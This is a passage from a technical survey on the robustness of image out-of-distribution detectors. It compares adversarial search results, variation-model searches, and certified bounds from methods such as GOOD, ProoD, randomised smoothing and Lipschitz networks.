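where c is a cutoff that 95% of in-distribution images exceed. With c = 0.6, an input with a median of 0.8 scores 1.8 if its spread is 0.01 but only 0.9 if its spread is 0.1. An input with a median of 0.5 scores 0.5 whatever its spread. This prevents the method from rewarding outliers whose scores are steady but low.

Stoica and colleagues altered outliers and in-distribution images in separate tests. The table shows the average AUROC over six outlier datasets for CIFAR-10. The detector fDBD estimates how close an input is to the classifier's decision boundaries, and PRO alters each input to lower its familiarity before scoring it.

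| Detector | Outliers altered, 2/255 | In-distribution altered, 2/255 | Outliers altered, 8/255 | In-distribution altered, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier confidence | 0.578 | 0.684 | 0.038 | 0.279 |
| fDBD | 0.695 | 0.762 | 0.179 | 0.355 |
| fDBD with PRO | 0.749 | 0.827 | 0.196 | 0.541 |
| fDBD with ROSS | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.588 | 0.591 |

PRO helps mainly when the in-distribution images are altered, whereas ROSS helps about equally in both tests. But at 8/255 even ROSS is not far above chance, and a test that altered both kinds of image at once would be harder still.

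Adding more noise makes ROSS more robust up to a point, but worse at ordinary detection. With a different base score, noise with a standard deviation of 0.025 gave an AUROC of 0.912 on unaltered images and 0.189 on outliers altered by 8/255. Raising the standard deviation to 0.1 changed these to 0.847 and 0.543. At 0.25 they were 0.588 and 0.505, because so much noise obscured the images.

### Weak searches

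A detector can look robust because the search failed to find an input that it misses. Suppose a detector flags images that score above 0.3, and the lowest score in the ball around an outlier is 0.1. If the search stops at an image that scores 0.4, the test counts the outlier as caught. Chen and colleagues note that a search therefore gives only a lower bound on the detector's error under perturbation.

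Three tests of ATOM show how much results can vary. All three used CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data. Yoon and colleagues used images of house numbers as outliers, as did Mirzaei and Mathis, while Li, Chang and Chen averaged over six other datasets.

| Test | Images altered | Largest change | Search | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Outliers | 2.55/255 | 20,000 steps without gradients | 0.996 | 0.992 |
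| Li, Chang and Chen | Both | 8/255 | 10 gradient steps | 0.882 | 0.726 |
| Mirzaei and Mathis | Both | 8/255 | 1,000 gradient steps, 10 starts | 0.892 | 0.047 |

The tests differ in several ways, including how the researchers trained ATOM, so they do not isolate the effect of the search. But the first result alone would make ATOM look almost immune to small perturbations. Mirzaei and Mathis give similar reasons for the gap between their results and those in earlier papers. The original ALOE experiments allowed changes of only 1/255 by default, and the ATD paper tested on a mixture of outlier datasets that included easy ones such as handwritten digits.

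#### Steps and restarts

The score usually has many low points within a ball, and gradient descent stops at whichever one it reaches. Restarting from another random point may lead to a lower one. If one start has a 20% chance of finding an image that the detector misses, ten independent starts have an 89% chance.

The steps must also be long enough for the search to cross the ball and short enough to follow the score as it curves. Mirzaei and Mathis set the step size to 2.5ε divided by the number of steps, so a search can travel 2.5ε in total, which is more than the ball's width of 2ε. The ten-step search in the SaGD experiments can travel equally far, but each of its steps is 100 times longer.

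#### Aiming at the detector

A search must also target the detector's own score, because a detector can withstand an attack on the classifier and still fail when its score is attacked. Chen and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 images by up to 1/255 to make the classifier choose a wrong label. At a false-alarm rate of 5% on unaltered images, the confidence detector flagged only 11% of the altered ones, which they count as a success because the images are still in-distribution. When they targeted the detector instead, with the same limit on alterations, its AUROC fell to 0.103.

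A serious concern about the SaGD results is that Li, Chang and Chen do not say whether their attacks targeted the detector's score or the classifier's label. One attack left SaGD's AUROC unchanged at 0.958. For a variant of SaGD trained on a different kind of perturbation, an attack raised the AUROC from 0.603 on unaltered images to 0.952. An effective search against the detector could not have raised the AUROC, because leaving the images unaltered would have done more damage. The attacks probably targeted the classifier, and if so, the figures are little evidence of how well SaGD resists a search aimed at its own score.

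For ROSS, the main search followed the gradient of the underlying detector's score instead of the final score. Stoica and colleagues also tried an adapted search that targets ROSS itself by averaging gradients over random noise. At 4/255, this search was weaker, leaving the AUROC about three points higher than the main search did. They argue that noise makes the averaged gradients less accurate. The comparison supports using the simpler search, but a better search adapted to ROSS could still lower the AUROC further.

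Mirzaei and Mathis tested AROS against more varied attacks. On CIFAR-100 outliers, its AUROC was 0.801 under PGD, 0.789 under AutoAttack, which combines several searches, and 0.764 under an adaptive version of AutoAttack. They also tried images designed to fool other networks, which can lower the AUROC more than a direct search if a defence only makes its gradients useless. With changes of up to 16/255, AROS's AUROC was at least 0.823 on these images, compared with 0.703 under direct PGD. The gradients therefore seem to be informative, but the AUROC fell with each stronger search, which suggests that the true minimum is below 0.764.

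### Realistic variations

Yoon and colleagues search variation models instead of perturbation balls. A function g turns a short list of settings z into an image, and the tester looks for the settings that minimise s(g(z)). They use three such functions:

- The geometric model has five settings. It rotates an outlier by up to 45 degrees, shifts it by up to ten pixels in either direction, rescales it and slants it.
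- The colour model has four settings, which change the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue.
- The generator model uses StyleGAN2, an image generator trained on the outlier dataset. Its 64 settings produce new house numbers instead of altering existing ones.

Small perturbations and geometric changes each produce images that the other cannot. Rotating a digit by 20 degrees can turn a white pixel black, which puts the image far outside any small perturbation ball. No combination of the five geometric settings produces the faint, precisely chosen noise of a PGD attack.

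#### Turning the score into a sampling distribution

Gradient descent is a poor method for this problem because the score can have low points at very different settings. Suppose a house number scores 0.8 when rotated by −30 degrees and 0.3 when rotated by 20 degrees, with higher scores in between. A search that starts at −25 degrees and moves only to lower scores will stop at −30 degrees and miss the lower score at 20 degrees.

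Yoon and colleagues instead define a probability distribution over the settings,

p(z) = exp(−s(g(z))/T) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one and T is the temperature. Settings that produce familiar-looking outliers have a low score and therefore a high probability. The temperature determines how strongly the distribution favours them. If two images score 1 and 3, the first is 7.4 times as probable at T = 1, but only 1.2 times as probable at T = 10. At T = 0.1 the ratio is about 485 million. As T approaches zero, almost all the probability moves to the lowest score, and sampling becomes equivalent to solving the original problem.

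The search draws from this distribution using the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo that repeatedly proposes a small random change to the settings. It always accepts a change that lowers the score and accepts one that raises the score by Δ with probability exp(−Δ/T). At T = 1, it accepts an increase of 1 about 37% of the time, so it can leave a shallow low point and reach a deeper one. At T = 0.1, it would accept such an increase about once in 22,000 attempts and would usually get stuck.

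The searches used T = 1 and detector scores rescaled to have a variance of 1 on in-distribution images. There were 5,000 searches of 2,000 steps each, and the lowest-scoring image from each was kept. The method uses only the detector's scores, so it also works on detectors whose gradients are unavailable. On geometric variations of house numbers, it found lower scores than a method that improves one setting at a time.

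#### Results for house numbers

The table shows the AUROC of six detectors with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data. CSI learns features by comparing differently transformed copies of images, without example outliers.

| Detector | Unaltered | Small perturbations | Geometric | Colour | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | 0.998 | 0.630 | 0.940 | 0.992 | 0.893 |
| ATOM | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.908 | 0.974 | 0.616 |
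| Outlier exposure | 0.997 | 0.566 | 0.751 | 0.953 | 0.620 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.993 | 0.581 | 0.747 | 0.484 | 0.169 |
| ACET | 0.966 | 0.905 | 0.753 | 0.868 | 0.425 |
| GOOD | 0.943 | 0.714 | 0.565 | 0.664 | 0.515 |

The first four detectors perform almost identically on unaltered house numbers, but very differently under the searches. ATOM withstands small perturbations far better than CSI, but CSI does far better against the generator. ACET and GOOD were both trained to resist small perturbations, yet rotation, scaling and similar changes lower their AUROC to 0.753 and 0.565. A detector that is robust to one set of outliers may therefore not be robust to another, even when both sets are variations on house numbers.

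CSI is trained with transformations similar to the geometric and colour variations, which is probably why these variations reduce its performance only slightly.

The worst image found for CSI, the generated house number it scored as most familiar, scored as less familiar than 6,866 of 10,000 in-distribution photographs. To catch that image, CSI would also have to flag the other 31% of the photographs. ATOM would have to flag about 85%.

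The ranking also depends on the source of the outliers. CSI was more robust than ATOM to generated house numbers, but when Yoon and colleagues trained the generator on celebrities' faces instead, CSI's AUROC was 0.484 and ATOM's was 0.771.

The images the searches found also show what misleads each detector. The Mahalanobis detector tended to accept pink and cyan images, and SSD, which also learns features without labels, accepted photographs of women with blond hair. Detectors of similar design often missed the same images, but outlier exposure and CSI each flagged the other's worst cases. Combining the two might therefore catch more outliers, although a new search could target the combination. Flagging every image that either detector flags would also add false alarms.

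#### Newer detectors

All these detectors date from 2022 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. Mirzaei and Mathis later tested AROS and others on 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and image compression. With corrupted CIFAR-10 images as the in-distribution data and corrupted CIFAR-100 images as outliers, the average AUROC was 0.818 for AROS, 0.707 for ATOM and 0.681 for CSI. These experiments test newer detectors on realistic variation, but they use standard corruptions instead of searching for the most harmful ones. Stoica and colleagues leave generated images and realistic variations to future work, so ROSS's robustness to them is unknown.

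### Rare failures and mistaken outliers

One objection to these tests is that the worst case may almost never occur. If a detector fails on one millionth of the permitted settings, and a camera produces all settings equally often, the detector will miss one image in a million on average. The search result doesn't show how often misses occur, because the search favours settings with low scores. A tester can estimate the frequency by drawing settings at random.

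How often a detector misses outliers matters less when someone is trying to get past it, because that person can repeatedly send a single image that it misses. The average matters more for accidental inputs, but some detectors fail on those too. In tests by Mirzaei and Mathis, unoptimised random noise lowered ATOM's AUROC on CIFAR-100 outliers from 0.942 to 0.573, but lowered AROS's only from 0.882 to 0.843.

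Another objection is that the image found may not be a true outlier. Yoon and colleagues found that their generator, which normally made realistic images, sometimes produced noise-like ones during a search. They kept these images because they were clearly not CIFAR-10 photographs, but a detector's failures on them are weak evidence of how it handles realistic house numbers.

A generator meant to produce outliers may sometimes produce an image that isn't one, and this can distort a search much more than a random test. Suppose a tester trains a generator on pickup trucks, and one in 1,000 of its images shows an ordinary truck, which the detector rightly accepts. In a random test of 5,000 images, about five would wrongly count as misses, which would barely change the result. But a search of 2,000 steps would come across an ordinary truck about 86% of the time if its steps were independent, and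 would probably keep it because of its low score. The detector would then seem to fail badly, even though it was right to accept the image. A person therefore needs to look at the images a search finds, especially when the outliers resemble the training data.

### When a search finds nothing

A search can fail even when the detector misses some outliers. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm reaches every low point only if it runs for long enough. The generator has 64 settings, and dividing each into positive and negative values gives 2⁶⁴ regions, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. All the searches together examined 10 million images, so they visited at most one region in 1.8 trillion.

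A search over only five settings can also miss the variation that looks most familiar to the detector. For CSI, the AUROC on faces was 0.890 before the geometric search and 0.892 after it. The unaltered photograph is one of the permitted variations, so a complete search over the same photographs could not have raised the AUROC. The algorithm starts from random settings, and some searches probably never found a variation that looked as familiar as the original.

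When a detector withstands a search, the result also applies only to the sources that the tester started from. Yoon and colleagues searched variations of house numbers and faces, and they acknowledge that even a perfect result would not guarantee that a detector catches all possible outliers. Within a chosen set, a search with more steps and more starting points is more likely to find an outlier that the detector misses, but only a proof that covers every image in the set can show that there are none.

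## Certified limits on confidence near known outliers

A certificate for a perturbation ball proves that the classifier's confidence stays below some limit at every point in the ball around one outlier. If the detector accepts only inputs with confidence above that limit, it flags the whole ball, including images that no search would have reached. If the limit is above the detector's threshold, the proof doesn't show whether the detector would accept any point in the ball, because the true maximum confidence may be much lower than the limit.

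### Interval bound propagation

In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) compute such limits with interval bound propagation, a technique from earlier work on certifying classifiers. It replaces every number in the network with an interval that must contain it, computing the intervals layer by layer.

Suppose the input is (0.5, 0.2) and each coordinate may move by 0.1. The first coordinate then lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the second between 0.1 and 0.3. A unit in the next layer has weights 1 and −2 and a bias of 0.1, followed by a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The unit's sum is largest when the first coordinate is high and the second is low, and smallest in the opposite case:

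0.6 − 2 · 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.5

0.4 − 2 · 0.3 + 0.1 = −0.1

After the ReLU, the unit's output z therefore lies between 0 and 0.5. For a whole layer, let W⁺ contain the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. If u and l are the upper and lower limits from the previous layer, the new limits are

u′ = ReLU(W⁺u + W⁻l + b) and l′ = ReLU(W⁺l + W⁻u + b).

A classifier turns its final outputs, called logits, into probabilities. If the logits for two classes are 2z and 0, the probability of the first class is 1/(1 + e^(−2z)). Since z is at most 0.5, the classifier's confidence is at most 0.731 anywhere in the ball. At the unaltered input, z is 0.2 and the confidence is 0.599.

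The limit is exact in this example, because the input (0.6, 0.1) reaches it. In larger networks the limits are usually too high, because the method ignores how the values of different units depend on each other. Suppose a second unit is identical to the first, and the logits are 2z₁ and 2z₂. The logits are always equal, so the true confidence is 0.5 throughout the ball. Interval arithmetic allows z₁ to be 0.5 while z₂ is 0, so it still gives a limit of 0.731. These errors build up from layer to layer, and for a network trained in the ordinary way the final limit is typically close to 1.

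Bitterwolf and colleagues avoid part of the error by bounding the differences between logits directly. If the logits are 2z and z, separate intervals allow a difference of 1, but the difference is simply z and can't exceed 0.5. With D(k, j) as the upper limit on how far logit k can exceed logit j, they obtain

confidence ≤ max over k of 1 / Σⱼ exp(−D(k, j)).

### Training a classifier to have low limits

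Their training method, GOOD, makes these limits part of the training objective. It adds the ordinary classification loss on in-distribution images to a penalty on example outliers,

log(D²/2 + 1),

where D is the largest limit on any difference between logits in the outlier's ball. When D is zero, the classifier gives every class the same probability throughout the ball. Early in training D can be enormous, and the logarithm keeps it from swamping the classification loss. A D of 1,000, for instance, gives a penalty of only about 13. The method also starts with small balls and enlarges them gradually, since training can otherwise fail completely.

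The example outliers were 50 million small photographs from the web. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from this collection, but it still contained other pictures of CIFAR-10 classes. A classifier can't have low confidence throughout the ball around a photograph of a truck and high confidence on nearly identical trucks in its training data. Penalising high confidence around such photographs therefore also lowers the classifier's confidence on familiar images.

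GOOD therefore exempts the hardest outliers from the worst-case penalty. In each batch, the GOOD₈₀ version applies this penalty to the 80% of outliers for which it is lowest, and for the rest it penalises only confidence on the unaltered image. The exemption is sensible for mislabelled trucks, but it also covers genuine outliers that resemble the training data, which a detector is most likely to miss.

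Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate the result with a photograph of a chimpanzee from CIFAR-100. An outlier-exposure classifier has low confidence on the original, but a search within a radius of 0.01 finds a version that it classifies with high confidence. On a colour scale of 0 to 1, this radius allows changes of about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps. GOOD₈₀'s confidence is proven to stay below 22.7% everywhere within the same radius, and the lowest possible confidence with ten classes is 10%.

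### Clean, adversarial and guaranteed AUROC

Bitterwolf and colleagues summarise many balls in one number, the worst-case AUROC. They pair each in-distribution image with each outlier and count the share of pairs in which the image has higher confidence than the highest confidence in the ball around the outlier. Nobody can compute this share exactly for a large network, so they report a lower and an upper bound.

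Suppose the classifier has a confidence of 0.70 on a photograph of a frog and 0.30 on one of a chimpanzee. A search of the ball around the chimpanzee image finds an image with a confidence of 0.50, and the proven upper limit for the ball is 0.80. The pair counts as correct for the clean AUROC, which uses 0.30, and for the adversarial AUROC, which uses 0.50, but as wrong for the guaranteed AUROC, which uses 0.80. All three leave the in-distribution images unaltered. The worst-case AUROC is at least the guaranteed AUROC and at most the adversarial AUROC.

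The table shows results for GOOD₁₀₀, which exempts no outliers. None of the test datasets supplied training outliers.

| In-distribution data | Radius | Outliers | Clean | Adversarial | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | Greyscale photographs | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.994 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | Clothing | 1.000 | 0.965 | 0.780 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | Handwritten letters | 0.990 | 0.538 | 0.033 |
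| House numbers | 0.03 | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.981 |

The certificate is nearly as good as the ordinary test result for house numbers, but it guarantees almost nothing for handwritten letters, where the worst-case AUROC could be anywhere from 0.033 to 0.538. The guarantee for letters is this weak even though the classifier's average confidence was 27% on unaltered letters and 98% on digits.

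CIFAR-10 is harder. With CIFAR-100 images as outliers and a radius of 0.01, the results depend heavily on how many training outliers receive the worst-case penalty.

| Share with worst-case penalty | Clean | Adversarial | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.929 | 0.225 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.896 | 0.382 | 0.248 |
| 80% | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
| 100% | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |

Bitterwolf and colleagues consider the 80% setting the best compromise, but its guaranteed AUROC is below the 0.5 that random scores achieve on unaltered images. The guarantee still proves an advantage over outlier exposure, whose AUROC fell to 0.110 under their search for adversarial perturbations. It does not prove an advantage over ACET, which trains on such perturbations and had an adversarial AUROC of 0.745. ACET's guaranteed AUROC was zero because the proof failed, so its true worst-case AUROC could be anywhere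 from zero to 0.745.

GOOD₈₀ classified 90.1% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, the same as ordinary training. Accuracy is far lower when interval methods certify the labels of in-distribution images. Bitterwolf and colleagues cite 71.2% for one such CIFAR-10 classifier, at a slightly smaller radius. The difference makes sense because a classifier can be uniformly unsure around an image of a chimpanzee without losing the fine distinctions it needs to tell cats from dogs.

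### A separate certified discriminator

GOOD has to use a fairly shallow network to keep the intervals narrow, which limits its accuracy. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, move the proof into a second, smaller network. Their method, ProoD, trains this discriminator to estimate the probability d(x) that an input is in-distribution, and uses interval bounds to keep d low in the balls around example outliers. An ordinary deep classifier supplies class probabilities c(y|x). With K classes, the combined probability of class y is

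d(x) · c(y|x) + (1 − d(x)) / K.

If d is near zero, every class gets a probability close to 1/K, whatever the classifier's output. Since c(y|x) can't exceed 1, the combined confidence is at most

1/K + (1 − 1/K) · d(x).

With ten classes and a proven limit of 0.2 on d in some ball, the confidence there is at most 0.28. This bound holds whatever the classifier's architecture, and the proof requires one limit, on d, instead of one for every pair of classes. When Meinke and colleagues tried to train GOOD on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, its accuracy stayed below 25%.

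The discriminator alone underestimates the probability that an input is in-distribution, because its training weights worst-case outliers and in-distribution images equally. ProoD corrects this by adding a constant Δ to the discriminator's output, which multiplies the odds that an input is in-distribution by e^Δ. It then keeps the discriminator fixed and trains the classifier with outlier exposure on the combined probabilities. The correction weakens the guarantee. With Δ = 3, an upper limit of 0.2 on d becomes 0.83, and the upper limit on confidence rises from 0.28 to 0.85.

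Every row of the table uses a radius of 0.01. The last two rows are for ImageNet photographs of nine types of animal, which have a much higher resolution than CIFAR-10 images.

| In-distribution data | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, ProoD | Outliers | Clean | Adversarial | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 95.0% | House numbers | 0.983 | 0.541 | 0.533 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.4% | 77.2% | House numbers | 0.915 | 0.198 | 0.197 |
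| ImageNet animals | 96.3% | 97.3% | Flowers | 0.969 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| ImageNet animals | 96.3% | 97.3% | Aircraft | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.674 |

ProoD keeps the accuracy and clean detection of an ordinary classifier, and its guarantees did not weaken on larger images. On CIFAR-10 its guarantees are similar to GOOD's or slightly weaker. The adversarial and guaranteed figures almost coincide, so a tighter proof would hardly improve the guarantees. A guaranteed AUROC of 0.197 therefore reflects real weakness under perturbation. For aircraft, the discriminator alone has a guaranteed AUROC of 0.893, much higher than the combination's 0.674, but its clean AUROC is only 0.928.

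Certificates also prevent researchers from overestimating a detector's robustness because their searches were too weak. Meinke and colleagues retrained ACET with their own outliers and attacked it with a more varied set of searches, which lowered its AUROC on CIFAR-100 images to 0.040. No search can lower ProoD's AUROC below its certified bound, because the proof covers every image in the ball.

#### Guarantees at a threshold

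A detector with a guaranteed AUROC above 0.5 may still have no guarantee of rejecting any outliers at a practical threshold. Suppose the proven limit on confidence is 0.85 for every outlier. Most in-distribution photographs have a confidence near 1, which is above this limit, so the guaranteed AUROC is high. But to accept 95% of in-distribution photographs, the detector may have to accept any input with a confidence above 0.70. The certificate then does not rule out that the detector accepts at least one image in every ball.

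In *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) tested these certificates with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and eight outlier datasets, including two kinds of random noise. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, ProoD's certificates did not rule out a miss rate of 100%. GOOD's certificates limited the average miss rate to 72%, but GOOD made the classifier less accurate.

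#### Far from the training data

ProoD has a second guarantee, which needs no outlier at the centre. It applies along the ray βx, where x is any nonzero input and β grows. A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions and is linear in each, so the ray eventually stays in one region. There, each unit in the last hidden layer either stays constant or grows linearly with β, because a ReLU output is never negative and so can't fall without limit.

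ProoD forces all the discriminator's final weights to be negative. If the output of at least one hidden unit keeps growing, the discriminator's output falls without limit, so d approaches zero and the combined confidence approaches 1/K. For example, if the only hidden output is 2β, the final weight is −0.5 and the bias is 3, the discriminator's output is 3 − β. As β rises from 1 to 10, d falls from 0.88 to 0.0009. With ten classes, the confidence at β = 10 is below 10.1%. Meinke and colleagues found that at least one unit grew in every case they checked.

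Franco and colleagues point out that this may not improve detection in practice, because programs usually scale inputs to a fixed range. An X-ray with colour values between 0 and 1 is not far away in this sense.

### Averaging over random noise

Randomised smoothing limits confidence without examining the network's layers. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an input and averages the classifier's probabilities over them. Nearby inputs have almost the same distribution of noisy copies, so their averages can't differ much. For any network, the average probability of a class changes by at most √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.8/σ, per unit of Euclidean distance.

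Franco and colleagues use this fact to certify outlier detectors. If p is the highest averaged probability at an input and exceeds one half, they prove that the averaged confidence is at most

p + √(2/π) · Φ⁻¹(p)

within a distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With their σ of 0.12, the formula gives these values:

| p at the outlier | Certified distance | Limit on confidence |
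|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.015 | 0.65 |
| 0.60 | 0.030 | 0.80 |
| 0.65 | 0.046 | 0.96 |
| 0.70 | 0.063 | 1.12 |

A limit above 1 is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The formula is therefore useful only for p between 0.5 and about 0.66, and for distances up to about 0.05. A change of 0.05 can alter about 166 of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image by one brightness level each, whereas GOOD's ball of radius 0.01 allows every value to change by up to two levels.

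Interval bounds hold with certainty for the network itself. Smoothing bounds hold for the averaged classifier, so the deployed system must also average over noisy copies of each input. This average can't be computed exactly. Franco and colleagues estimate p from 10,000 copies of each image and accept a 0.1% chance that each estimate fails, so on average one in 1,000 certificates could be false. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) says smoothing's main weakness is the time it takes.

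#### DISTRO

Franco and colleagues' detector, DISTRO, combines ProoD with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. The diffusion model denoises each input in one step before it reaches ProoD's classifier, while ProoD's discriminator still supplies the certificate for perturbation balls. On CIFAR-10, both systems had a clean AUROC of 0.987 and a guaranteed AUROC of about 0.595, but DISTRO had an adversarial AUROC of 0.832, compared with 0.642 for ProoD.

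The gain of 0.190 is empirical, and Franco and colleagues acknowledge that the randomness of diffusion makes standard attacks much less effective. When they retrained the methods with the same type of network and the same outliers, the gain shrank to 0.071.

They also report a guaranteed AUROC based on smoothing, which was 0.890 for DISTRO and 0.524 for ProoD. This is not a lower limit on the worst-case AUROC, because they replace the confidence of in-distribution images with its upper limit too, which overstates how familiar these images are. They also give a score of zero to any input whose p is one half or less, as if its confidence were proven to be zero throughout the ball. This step is unnecessary, because the limit on how fast the average changes holds for every p. For instance, an outlier with p = 0.2 stays below 0.5 within a distance of 0.045.

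Another of their results cannot be right as printed. For a retrained version of ATOM, a detector trained on informative outliers, they list a guaranteed AUROC of 0.976 and an adversarial AUROC of 0.628 for balls of the same radius. The guaranteed value is a lower bound on the AUROC under any attack within that radius, so the adversarial value cannot be below it.

### Networks with a known slope

A builder can also limit how fast a score changes by constraining the network. A function is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than the distance its input moves. Béthune, Novello and colleagues (2023), in *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, build a detector from such a network. If it gives an in-distribution image a familiarity score of 0.5 and an outlier 0.2, altering each image by a distance of 0.1 can narrow the 0.3 gap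 by at most 0.2, so the in-distribution image still scores higher. This certificate requires no computation beyond the scores, and it covers alterations to both kinds of image.

The training needs no collection of outliers, because it starts from random points in the input space and moves them towards the estimated edge of the familiar region, where they serve as outliers for the next round. If these points filled the rest of the space, leaving only a small gap, the ideal network would compute the distance to the edge of P's support, positive inside and negative outside. Such a detector would flag everything beyond the support, so it would be very close to robust to any input.

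Real networks fall well short of this ideal. With one handwritten digit as the familiar class and the other nine as outliers, the average AUROC was 0.955, and the certified AUROC was 0.932 for perturbations with a Euclidean size of up to 8/255. The same test on CIFAR-10's classes gave 0.574 and 0.531. On larger photographs, with cats as familiar and dogs as outliers, the AUROC barely exceeded 0.55 even without perturbations. Béthune and colleagues attribute this partly to the use of Euclidean distance between pixels, which is a poor measure of how much the content of two photographs differs.

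Ordinary networks have a slope limit too, but finding a useful value is difficult. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey, explains that multiplying the limits of the individual layers usually gives a number that is far too large. If each of five layers can stretch distances by up to a factor of 3, the product is 243, although the whole network might never stretch them by more than a factor of 10. A certificate based on the product would cover a distance about 24 times shorter than one based on the factor of 10.

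*Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) uses a tighter proof for networks with no special training. It splits the search for the highest confidence into a separate problem for each layer and adds penalties for disagreement between layers. Any choice of penalties gives a valid upper limit, so the method can adjust the penalties to lower that limit. For a CIFAR-10 network with CIFAR-100 outliers, this raised the certified AUROC from 0 to 0.29. Meinke and colleagues note that training with interval bounds gives significantly better guarantees.

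Berrada and colleagues also certify an outlier against a set of noise distributions. The proof limits the average confidence under each distribution, so individual noisy images may exceed the limit. This makes the guarantee more useful against a faulty sensor than against an adversary, who can choose the single worst image.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) certifies a related task on larger images: rejecting those that an attacker has altered to change their label. It reports certified shares of 63% to 80% for pre-trained ImageNet classifiers. Its full guarantee requires a network whose slope limit is known exactly, and it does not cover new classes of object. Among recent outlier detectors, AROS (Mirzaei and Mathis) uses stability theorems and ROSS (Stoica and colleagues) uses smoothing, but both groups measured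 robustness by searching for attacks.

### From one ball to any input

A CIFAR-10 image is a point in a cube with 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value. A ball of radius 0.01 is a smaller cube with sides of at most 0.02, so its share of the volume is at most

0.02³⁰⁷² ≈ 10⁻⁵²¹⁹.

Certificates around all 50 million of GOOD's training outliers would cover at most about 10⁻⁵²¹¹ of the cube. Even with a tenfold larger radius, one ball would fill at most 10⁻²¹⁴⁷ of it.

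Measuring by volume exaggerates the gap in one respect, because nearly all of the cube looks like random static. Uniform noise is a random sample of points from the cube, and GOOD₁₀₀ separates it from CIFAR-10 photographs with a guaranteed AUROC of 0.990. The detector therefore probably flags most of the cube by volume, but that part of the cube contains practically no photographs.

The more serious limitation is that a certificate for one photograph does not cover another photograph of the same subject. Brightening the chimpanzee photograph by three levels, which nobody would notice, already takes it outside the certified ball, and a second photograph of the same chimpanzee is much further away. Yoon and colleagues' geometric search brought GOOD close to chance on house numbers, but this does not contradict the certificates, because the altered images lie outside the balls.

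In *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023) introduce INVPROP, a method that encloses all the inputs on which a classifier is confident. Any input outside the enclosure is certain to be flagged, whether or not it is near a known outlier. They tested this on a network with two inputs. With the input space divided into four parts, INVPROP took 12 seconds to compute an enclosure only 1.14 times as large as the true region.

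Scaling this up to photographs is difficult. Kotha and colleagues have used INVPROP on a network with 8,112 inputs, but they were checking ordinary robustness near given images. For inputs with many dimensions, they recommend box-shaped enclosures, which set a lowest and a highest value for each coordinate. Almost every colour value is close to 0 in some familiar photograph and close to 1 in another, so a single box containing all the photographs the classifier should accept would fill nearly the whole cube.

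#### What carries over to unseen datasets

Bitterwolf and colleagues and Meinke and colleagues both stress that their guarantees generalise to datasets not used in training. This is an achievement, since training could have produced low limits only around the example outliers. The limit on confidence is proved for the ball around each test image, but the guaranteed AUROC is a measurement, averaged over the balls around the images chosen for testing.

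Suppose a detector's confidence is certified to stay below its threshold for 600 of 1,000 photographs of wood pellets. For each of those 600, this is guaranteed whatever an adversary does within the ball. Among new photographs of pellets from the same source, the share with certificates is probably between 57% and 63%. That range is an ordinary statistical estimate and applies only to that source. Results can differ greatly between sources. For example, GOOD's digit classifier had a guaranteed AUROC of 0.994 on greyscale photographs and 0.033 on letters.

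Meinke and colleagues considered a stricter measure based on the single worst image in the whole outlier dataset. They rejected it as uninteresting because one outlier with high confidence would bring it close to zero. Robustness to any out-of-distribution input requires exactly this stricter property, and certificates around other images cannot establish it. A system can compute the limit for each new input as it arrives, but if the classifier is confident about an unaltered X-ray, even the tightest possible limit on confidence in the ball around that X-ray will be high.

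## Guarantees far from the training data and on false alarms

A certificate for a perturbation ball starts from a known outlier. Other guarantees need no known outliers, but each limits only one of a detector's two errors, missed outliers or false alarms. Some classifiers provably have low confidence on every input far enough from the training data, which limits missed outliers in that region. Other methods limit false alarms by checking whether an input's features leave the subspace that in-distribution features occupy, or by ranking its score among those of held-out images.

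### Why ReLU networks are confident far away

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that ordinary ReLU classifiers become overconfident far from their training data. As β grows, the ray βx from any input x eventually stays in one of the network's finitely many linear regions, where every logit changes at a constant rate. Along almost every ray, the gap between the logit with the highest rate and the others grows without limit, so the probability of its class tends to 1.

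Suppose a classifier takes a single number x as input and outputs two logits, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). For positive x the logits differ by x, so the confidence is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). This is 0.731 at x = 1, 0.993 at x = 5, and within about two billionths of 1 at x = 20. If the training data lie between −2 and 2, a detector that uses confidence as its score therefore rates the input 20 as more in-distribution than any training input.

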